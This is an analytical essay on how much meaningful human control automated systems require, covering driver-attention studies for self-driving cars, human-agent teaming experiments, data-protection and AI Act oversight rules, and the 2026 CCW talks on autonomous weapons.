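For an engineer, a minimum requirement such as the override beside the main road is a constraint. She must meet it, but she can choose the cheapest, fastest or safest design that does. On the degree view, control is a quantity to raise, like a car's fuel economy, and no particular amount is enough. On the context view, she again has a constraint to meet, but it changes as the system moves between situations.

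In symbols, let C be the amount of control that a design gives people, and V the value of everything else about it, such as its speed, safety and low cost:

- *Threshold view*: choose the design with the highest V for which C ≥ c, where c is the minimum.
- *Degree view*: choose the design with the highest C. If somebody decides that a unit of control is worth λ, choose the design with the highest V + λC.
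- *Context view*: choose the design with the highest V for which C(s) ≥ c(s) in every situation s where people can use it.

### Three design tasks

Suppose a team is designing a car that steers itself but needs its driver to watch the road. If there is a threshold for meaningful human control, the team can test ways of keeping the driver's attention until one meets it, then spend the rest of the budget on better brakes. Without a threshold, the team needs another reason to stop looking for better ways to keep the driver's attention.

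A design team could decide when to stop adding control by setting a price on it. Suppose the team values each percentage point of attention at €20 per car. A €100 camera that adds eight points is worth €160, so they install it. A second €100 camera that adds two points is worth only €40, so they don't. At €60 a point, they would install both. People who disagreed about how much control is enough would then disagree about the price. Without a minimum level of control, the team could also leave out the first camera if they found a valuable enough use for the money.

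With a threshold, the team doesn't have to decide how much control to trade for other benefits, but it does have to know what counts as meeting the threshold. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes a strict constraint, under which people can make all the moral decisions and machines make none. A machine may still carry out a decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits its target. But the paper also describes a spectrum between carrying out a moral decision and making one. A car that chooses how much room to leave a cyclist could be almost anywhere on that spectrum, depending on how precisely its designers specified the distance in advance. The team would have to decide where on the spectrum a machine starts to count as making moral decisions before it could apply the constraint.

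On the context view, the car also has to recognise when it has left the situation for which its level of human control was set. Suppose its driver may relax a little on the motorway but must watch closely in town. In their 2023 chapter, Calvert and colleagues report that drivers need between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 720 metres in 26 seconds, so it would have to warn the slowest drivers at least that far before the exit. The car can use a map to anticipate the exit, but not a sudden hazard such as a ladder that has just fallen off a van.

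Even an early warning may oblige the driver to take over without making her able to do so. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) treats towns as especially difficult because pedestrians and cyclists are less predictable than cars on a motorway. If the car handed over control whenever a street became complicated, the driver would have the most to take in just when she was least prepared.

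The required level may also depend on who is driving. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, write that control can vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and systems available. A schedule for cars might therefore be stricter for a tired driver, but the car could apply it only if it could detect tiredness.

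### An update that makes the driver less attentive

Now suppose the manufacturer sends its customers new software that drives better. They notice the improvement and start to watch the road less. With some invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the car per 100,000 km | 100 | 10 |
| Share of them that drivers correct | 95% | 60% |
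| Mistakes that nobody corrects per 100,000 km | 5 | 4 |

The update makes the car slightly safer, but drivers now miss four mistakes in ten instead of one in twenty. If these figures hold on every kind of road, three assessors could judge the car as follows:

| View and standard | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: drivers correct at least 80% everywhere | Pass | Fail |
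| Degree: more control is better | Worse tracking, more attentive drivers | Better tracking, less attentive drivers |
| Context: at least 50% on motorways and 90% in towns | Pass on both | Pass on motorways only |

The fall in attention is an assumption, but a plausible one. According to Calvert and colleagues, back-up drivers in Uber's test cars had to take over about once a mile in March 2017, while Waymo's had to do so about once every 5,000 miles in 2016. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that would be once every two minutes for an Uber driver and once every 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, for a Waymo driver. The figures don't show how attentive these drivers were, but it is hard to imagine anyone staying ready that long.

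The assessor with the single threshold rejects an update that reduces uncorrected mistakes by a fifth. This seems perverse if control matters only as a means to safety. It makes more sense if the driver has to answer for any crash, since drivers like her miss 40% of the car's mistakes. The manufacturer might avoid this problem by taking responsibility itself, provided its own engineers understood the car well enough. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, suggest that at higher levels of automation, designers or control-room operators may be better candidates for responsibility than drivers.

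An update might make a car do what its driver has reason to want more often, but leave her worse at correcting it. On the degree view, the assessor can't say whether control has gone up or down without a rule for combining these two changes. To recommend the update, the assessor would also have to decide how much any loss of control matters compared with the update's improvement in safety.

Under the context view, the manufacturer gets the most specific advice, which is to use the new software on motorways and keep the old software in towns. This could make matters worse, because after an hour on the motorway with software that rarely fails, the driver may not become more attentive when the car switches back. If she doesn't, she would correct far fewer than 95% of the old software's mistakes. The assessor would therefore have to test the whole journey as well as each kind of road.

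### Whether felt control matches measured control

All these verdicts depend on being able to measure how much control a driver has. George and colleagues tried to measure this in a May 2026 simulator study. They compared haptic shared control, where the driver and the automation steer together, with traded control, where the automation disengages when the driver intervenes.

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community in Delft, drove along a simulated rural road in virtual-reality headsets. They could steer but not use the pedals, and the car kept to 50 kilometres an hour. In each trial they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while five others came towards them. Each person drove manually once and then completed four trials with each steering system, in random order. In all eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The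 researchers had told participants that the car might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene.

After each automated trial, participants gave ratings, for example of how well the car had understood their intentions. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements of the participants' driving, including their reaction times, the force they used, and how strongly they and the automation pushed against each other.

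The researchers predicted eight differences in driving behaviour between the two steering systems and confirmed four. With haptic shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less force, took over more often and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. In a more tentative analysis, they also gave higher ratings for control, understanding the car and working with it. They felt about equally responsible with both systems.

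Two of the confirmed differences are hard to interpret. With haptic shared control, the researchers counted a reaction or takeover when the driver and the automation began to push against each other, but with traded control, they counted one when the driver's intervention took authority away from the automation. Drivers may seem to react sooner and take over more often with haptic shared control partly because of these definitions. The definitions don't affect the results for steering force and collision risk.

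Felt control matched measured control poorly. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour and confirmed only one. The more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. But the car was only following a recorded path, so this feeling didn't reflect any real understanding.

Contrary to their prediction, they also found that drivers who reacted later tended to feel *more* in control. This could be a fluke, because they ran 15 tests and the result (p = 0.014) would not be significant under a common correction that lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.05/15, or about 0.003. The link between pushing and feeling understood (p = 0.001) would still be significant.

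If the result is real, complacency might explain it, because people who feel in control may watch less carefully. George and colleagues doubt this, since haptic shared control gave drivers both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. But drivers could become complacent within each system even if one is better on both counts. The researchers also suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may feel more like being in control. Either way, a regulator who relied on the ratings might approve a car whose drivers felt confident because they were reacting late.

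The study had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed real links. George and colleagues present it as preliminary evidence for their method. They also say that feeling in control doesn't show that a driver meets the conditions for meaningful control.

### Tesla drivers who felt safe

Evidence from real roads points the same way. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used interviews with 103 drivers who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, of which 99 were good enough to analyse. They searched the transcripts for places where drivers mentioned a task, such as braking, shortly before they talked about safety or trust. Then they judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which was their test for tracking. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and staying in lane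 gives these totals:

| What the driver described | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. But drivers also felt safe in 13 of the 50 cases where they talked about safety and the car had failed in this way. Some of them were ready to correct it. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another braked when the car was too slow to stop. Other drivers assumed that the car knew better than they did. Someone who is ready to override the car plausibly has more control than someone who defers to it, but both would tell an interviewer that they feel safe.

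These numbers count passages in the interviews, not drivers or journeys. The researchers also judged tracking and feelings from the same passages, so a driver annoyed about a manoeuvre may have made the car sound worse on both. The word "comfort" was on the search lists for both safety and trust, which could make the two seem more closely related than they are. Because the study looked only at what drivers wanted, a car that did what its driver wanted by cutting off a cyclist could have counted as tracking.

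### Robots in a burning building

The firefighting researchers first asked experts how to measure control, in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, and have since tested control in experiments. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) asked 72 people to rescue victims from a simulated building with 14 offices. Each person worked with two software agents that stood in for firefighting robots.

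Like the robot the experts had discussed, both agents left the more morally sensitive decisions to the human, who could also take decisions back. To identify the sensitive decisions, the researchers had asked 54 people to rate situations, such as whether to send firefighters in to save someone critically injured, and had collected 1,153 data points. One agent kept more decisions for itself than the other. Depending on their group, participants received no extra information, a list of the features behind the agent's choice, or an account of the choice's possible consequences.

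People had more meaningful human control over the less autonomous agent, and more moral trust in it. This isn't surprising, as an agent that passes on more decisions leaves people more to control. The more useful finding for designers is that when the agents explained the potential consequences, people disagreed with them more often and took back more decisions, especially the morally sensitive ones. So designers may be able to increase human involvement without changing how autonomous a system is, though this doesn't mean people will make better decisions.

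*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes the method behind this work. The method combines objective and subjective indicators of tracing and involves asking for the reasons behind outcomes.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, propose measuring subjective, normative and moral control. They combine several measures in a study of pandemic triage, where people and software decide which patients to treat first. Participants reported a lower moral load when the software carried out triage by itself. An assessor shouldn't take a lower load as a sign that people have adequate control, because they may feel less burdened when they have stopped overseeing decisions for which they are still responsible.

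Together, these studies show that researchers can find differences between designs. None of them establishes a score that would count as enough control.

### A cliff or a slope

None of these studies shows whether control falls gradually or collapses at some point. George and colleagues compared only two steering systems, and Verhagen and colleagues compared only two levels of autonomy. Distinguishing a gradual decline from a collapse would require comparing more than two.

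Heikoop and colleagues come closest to describing a sharp threshold. They counted the skills and rules that a newly qualified European driver needs at each level of automation. Without automation, the driver needs 128 skills, from checking the oil to merging into traffic, and 254 rules. At Level 2, the counts fall only to 114 and 250, but at Level 3, where the car does all the driving under certain conditions, they can fall as low as 43 and 66. The researchers call the fall in skills a "massive drop" and describe the step beyond Level 3 as a possible "point-of-no-return", after which drivers could hardly take over even if they had to.

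But they derived these numbers from official documents, earlier research and their own reasoning, and didn't test them on drivers. Each skill has equal weight, so checking the oil adds as much to the total as steering. The drop may also come from the way engineers define the levels. A Level 3 car that drives itself only in traffic jams could still require all 114 skills, and the number might fall gradually as the car became able to handle more kinds of road. Above all, the count covers what drivers have to do and doesn't measure whether they are still able to do it.

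A better test would vary only how often the car fails, in small steps. Researchers could let the same car fail every five minutes, every half hour, every two hours or once a day, and record how many failures each driver corrected. They would have to look at each driver's results separately, because if ten drivers each stopped paying attention quite suddenly but at different points, their average would still decline smoothly.

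A sharp drop would give designers a strong practical reason to stay well above it, since a small change could greatly reduce control. It would also make a threshold near the drop less arbitrary. But it wouldn't show that control above the drop was enough, or that control below it was too little. The share of failures that drivers correct might fall suddenly from 99% to 90%, and both rates could be acceptable on an empty road. A gentle slope wouldn't refute the threshold view either, as the drink-driving limit shows.

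### A pass mark, a profile or a schedule

To apply a threshold, assessors need a pass mark and a measurement precise enough near that mark to tell a pass from a fail. Suppose at least 80% of drivers must avoid the motorcyclist, and 20 out of 24 do so in a test. That is 83%, but with so few drivers, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 93%, so the car might well be below the mark. The assessors would need to test more drivers, or could refuse to pass any car whose interval extends below 80%.

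On the degree view, a profile of separate scores is more useful than a total. For the updated car, the profile would show that tracking had improved but attention had fallen, so the manufacturer would know what to fix. Assessors can use the scores without a pass mark, but they must define them the same way for every design. An assessor who timed reactions differently in two cars, as George and colleagues did with their steering systems, might rank the cars in the wrong order.

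On the context view, assessors need a schedule of the level of control required in each situation, and a separate test for each situation. They must also check how reliably the system recognises the situations. Suppose a car recognises 90% of roadworks and warns the driver each time, and drivers have enough control at 95% of the roadworks they are warned about. If unwarned drivers never have enough control, drivers will have enough at only about 86% of all roadworks (0.95 × 0.90).

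On any view, testing a car before it goes on sale isn't enough, because both the car and its driver keep changing. Calvert and colleagues distinguish between deliberate updates, such as new software or driver training, and the gradual learning of drivers and cars on the road. They describe this learning mainly as a way to increase control, but it can also reduce control, as when a driver learns that nothing usually happens when she looks away.

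The simulator study could hardly have detected this. Its participants drove for only about 14 minutes and faced a failure in every automated trial, each of which lasted under two minutes, so anyone would have stayed alert. Assessors would have to test owners again after several months, even if the software hadn't changed, and after any update that made failures rarer. Calvert and colleagues suggest giving buyers a short course and a mock exam. If owners took a practical version of the exam and repeated it a year later, the manufacturer could see whether they had learned to use the car properly or had stopped paying attention to the road.

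## How laws and treaty texts set the required amount of human control

A regulator can require manufacturers to retest drivers after a year only if a law allows it, and the law's wording affects what the test has to show. Some laws set a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a person took part in a decision, which roughly matches the threshold view. Others are closer to the context view and require an amount of human control that varies with the risk or the situation. Laws based on the degree view alone are harder to find, perhaps because an instruction to give people as much control as possible is difficult to enforce.

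### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan is one example. The right has exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent.

Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications by itself, so Article 22 applies. The bank might hire a clerk to click "confirm" before each rejection goes out, then argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated. The clerk is in much the same position as the person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. If courts read "solely" literally, the bank would have a reason to employ her but not to give her any time or information.

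In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities warned companies against "fabricating human involvement" and required reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic. Courts can therefore catch token involvement, but they can also disagree about whether the same review was enough.

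In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to an earlier stage of a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have made a decision, and unlike SCHUFA, it couldn't explain the score.

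The answer to this yes-or-no question depends on how strongly a lender relies on the score, which is a matter of degree. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender who departs from the score in 1% of cases presumably still draws strongly on it, but it is less clear whether one who departs from it in 20% of cases does.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as organisations tell people about significant decisions and let them comment, contest the result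 and obtain human intervention. An organisation doesn't owe people these safeguards if its employees are meaningfully involved, so it has an incentive to exaggerate what they do.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said in AI guidance that predates the Act that reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. This helps distinguish the two analysts who both reject 1% of recommendations, one after careful checks and the other by accident, because records of what they examined might show which one assessed the recommendations.

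### Oversight in proportion to the risk

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than a person's involvement. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

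The Act adds a fixed minimum of human oversight for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule is easier to check than "commensurate" oversight, but it doesn't guarantee careful review, because two hurried officers can both confirm a wrong match.

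These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties apply, courts will have few chances to decide how much oversight is commensurate with a given risk.

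For most of the listed uses, the maker assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, so it is the first to decide how much human control is enough, although authorities can inspect the system later. Suppose a company makes hiring software and concludes that a manager needs ten seconds per applicant. Customers will probably prefer this to software that requires five minutes, so the company has a commercial reason to judge ten seconds sufficient. An inspector who disagrees has to argue about what is proportionate, which is harder than counting people to enforce a two-person rule.

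US Directive 3000.09 also does not specify how much human control is required. Since 2012 it has required "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Department of Defense kept when it updated the directive in 2023. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the appropriate level can vary with the mission and even between functions of a single weapon. A system that defends against drones might need less human input at the moment of firing than a weapon circling over a city.

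The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though some defensive systems are exempt and the department can waive the review when a military need is urgent. These officials may be stricter than the engineers who want their weapon approved. But they work for the department that will use it, so nobody outside the department has to agree that the weapon's level of human judgment is appropriate.

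### What a supervising driver must do

Vehicle rules are more specific, mainly because engineers can measure some signs of attention. Under UN Regulation No. 79, a car that keeps itself in its lane must show a warning if the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 15 seconds. By 30 seconds it must also sound an alarm, and if the driver doesn't respond, lane-keeping must switch off within another 30 seconds.

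These thresholds are clear, but they apply only to the driver's hands, and a driver can hold the wheel while watching a film. Under the newer Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that assist with more of the driving, the car must also monitor whether the driver is looking at the road. Where drivers look is a better sign of attention, but it doesn't show that they know what the car is likely to miss.

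A driver may be legally responsible for a crash even when the driver's task was very hard to do well. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, even though the company had disabled the car's emergency braking. A civil court can divide fault between the driver and the company. In one fatal crash, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had dropped his phone and looked down for it. In 2025 a Florida jury put two thirds of the fault on him and one third on Tesla, which contested the verdict.

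A jury can divide fault in this way without stating how much control would have been enough. Manufacturers learn that a poor design may cost them money, but have to guess what a better design would need to achieve.

### What states agreed about weapons in September 2026

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, after three years under its latest mandate, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text.

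The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the resulting elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specify how people exercise both, and list relevant measures. People must also be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

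Whether a weapon falls under the elements is a yes-or-no question. According to another United Nations transcript, shortly before the group adopted the text, the chair recorded its understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the definition by describing autonomous attack as a secondary feature.

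The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. If officers identify a particular column of tanks for the weapon to attack, they have determined the group themselves. If they set the weapon to attack any tanks it finds, it selects targets within a category and still meets the definition. Wood's tank-hunting weapon would therefore be covered in the second case, although he thinks it can be under meaningful human control. Being covered doesn't make a weapon illegal, but it does make it subject to the requirements on control.

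Some states wanted those requirements to be stronger. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for late changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a strict treaty, but Austria also regretted the late deletions.

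Predictability and traceability matter for more than the wording. If a text requires people to anticipate a weapon's effects but not that the weapon be predictable, a state has to infer the second requirement from the first. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states to keep the requirements for predictable and reliable targeting, because they were essential to making human control meaningful. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

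### A decision before launch, or the ability to act on it

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked states which factors should determine the "necessary amount and timing" of such control. During the final session, he proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

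The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a session transcript, records a long argument between delegations about this word order. Israel supported the change because readers might take "human judgment and control" to mean that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that the new order separates "human" from "control", as though a machine might control itself. The United Kingdom preferred the new order because states control their forces through organisation and procedures as well as human mechanisms. Norway called the change a major concession, but would consider it if the rest of the text preserved the essence of human control.

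A more important disagreement was about when people have exercised enough control. One proposed sentence allowed them to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. The commander whose weapon searches beside a main road for a day might reasonably conclude at launch that the attack would be lawful. On Pakistan's reading of the sentence, that determination might already satisfy the requirement, regardless of what she could do when refugees arrived in the tenth hour.

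Norway noted that the law of war requires attackers to take constant care, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. It built on a proposal from Ireland and wanted people to make the necessary legal judgments and also "retain the capacity" to give effect to them. The commander would then need some way to protect the refugees, such as an abort signal or a weapon that stops when it loses contact with her.

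Singapore doubted that states could put into practice a rule that people must be able to act on their judgments throughout an operation. It argued that this would require constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, so a person is unlikely to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that its wording required people to be able to apply a judgment whenever the law requires them to make one, not to have constant control. On that reading, the captain of a ship might do this mainly when he switches on its gun, while the commander at the roadside would still need to do it in the tenth hour.

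Israel thought requiring any human determination for each use went too far, because people can exercise judgment earlier, when they design a system or plan a mission. It wanted the text to focus on whether the outcome is lawful and leave the means to states. Investigators may sometimes find it easier to establish whom a weapon hit than what its commander was thinking, but a lawful outcome can be the result of luck, like the wolf classifier's correct answers.

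Pakistan identified a related difference between care and capacity. The Lieber Institute reports that the American delegation had rejected the term "human control" at the previous session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander can be as careful as possible and still have no means of stopping her weapon. She would comply with a law that requires only care, but if the law requires capacity, somebody has to give her the means before she launches.

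### A list of duties or a menu

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures for exercising control should be mandatory. The draft measures included limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, but no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum search area. The ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline and considered all of them necessary for autonomous weapons, even though the details would vary.

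Israel wanted the text to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. Canada likewise didn't read the list as requiring every item, since the right combination depends on the context. Bangladesh warned that such language would make essential safeguards optional. Norway praised the chair for a compromise that made the list neither mandatory nor optional.

This compromise satisfied both delegations and may have been good diplomacy, but it would be hard to apply. If an army limited its weapon to a small area but let it search there for a month, a critic could say that the army had ignored the measure on duration. The army could answer that a time limit wasn't appropriate because the area was empty. A legal adviser couldn't tell from the text whether the critic or the army was right.

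Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore an explicit reference to the number of engagements. Norway argued that a weapon which needs new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is more likely to act as its commander intended. A state would still have to choose the number. But if an order limited the weapon to three attacks, investigators could check whether it had made a fourth, which is much easier than checking whether the commander had exercised enough judgment.

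### Where some states want a prohibition

States that want a treaty generally propose banning some weapons and setting flexible rules for the rest. Austria called for a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. Panama wanted human control partly so that someone would be legally responsible for a war crime. According to ThePrint, in den Bosch told Reuters that supporters of new rules see gaps in accountability because existing law puts duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

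The prohibitions in the draft elements mostly repeated existing law. For example, they barred states from using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or from using them when people can't anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as the law requires. Such prohibitions are open to Trabucco's objection that they add nothing, though they may help legal advisers apply the old rules to new weapons.

The ICRC therefore also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or have people as their target profile, and limiting the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles.

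It had several reasons for protecting people. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack humans without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Armed groups might also acquire such weapons, and police forces might adopt them even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

The limit on objects is meant to deal with changes in an object's use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but not in the afternoon, when it carries commuters again. A weapon that recognises only the bus can't detect this change. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

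Restrictions on targets are easier to check than a general requirement of meaningful control, because an inspector can examine whether a weapon's target profile includes people without measuring how well its commander understands it. But the restrictions don't replace control, since a commander could attack tanks with a weapon she barely understood and hit a farm vehicle. The ICRC therefore wanted to keep the measures on human judgment and control as well.

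### Who decides what is appropriate

According to the Lieber Institute, the United States prefers flexible wording for three main reasons. It argues that existing law already requires human judgment in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. Fixed standards could also disadvantage American forces against enemies who ignore them. And commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons remain accountable anyway. Russia similarly sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and told the preparatory meeting that states should decide on the specific forms and methods of control.

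The argument that existing law already requires human judgment is stronger than the argument that commanders remain accountable. If the law already requires a commander to judge whether an attack is proportionate, repeating this in a treaty may add little. But holding commanders accountable doesn't give them the information or time they would need to deserve the blame.

To illustrate the problem, the Lieber Institute cites reports about Lavender, Israeli software that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and about 10% of the recommendations were reportedly wrong. The case shows how easily "appropriate" judgment could become a formality when people have to review too many targets. The Lieber Institute notes that the systems and rules in Gaza differed markedly from American doctrine,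 so this isn't direct evidence of how US forces would behave.

A yes-or-no test of human approval wouldn't have prevented this either, because a person approved every target. To catch the problem, a rule would have to require that the person have enough time and information to decide, or limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Under either rule, someone would have to check whether the military complied.

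A court can check whether people had enough control over an ordinary automated decision. The applicant who was refused a loan could challenge SCHUFA's secrecy in court, and Uber's drivers could appeal after losing. The family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon will seldom be able to find out how long its operator spent on the decision. Before the CCW text was adopted, Turkey stated that under it each state conducts legal reviews of weapons in accordance with its own obligations. Turkey also understood "control and human judgment" to create no legal standard beyond existing law. On Turkey's reading, the state that wants to use a weapon also judges whether its people have enough control over it.

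### Two more years of talks

States considered the elements at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners had asked for a mandate to finish negotiating such an agreement within a year.

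The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

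Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity. Both reactions were reasonable, because the conference started work on an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

A large majority of states favours a treaty. In a UN General Assembly committee a month before the conference, 163 states backed a call for negotiations, and campaigners counted more than 95 supporters at the conference. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others support. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules.

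Campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly, where a few opponents couldn't stop them. A treaty negotiated there could set a stricter standard for human control, but it would bind only the states that joined. If the major military powers stayed out, their commanders would still work under national rules, including the American directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".
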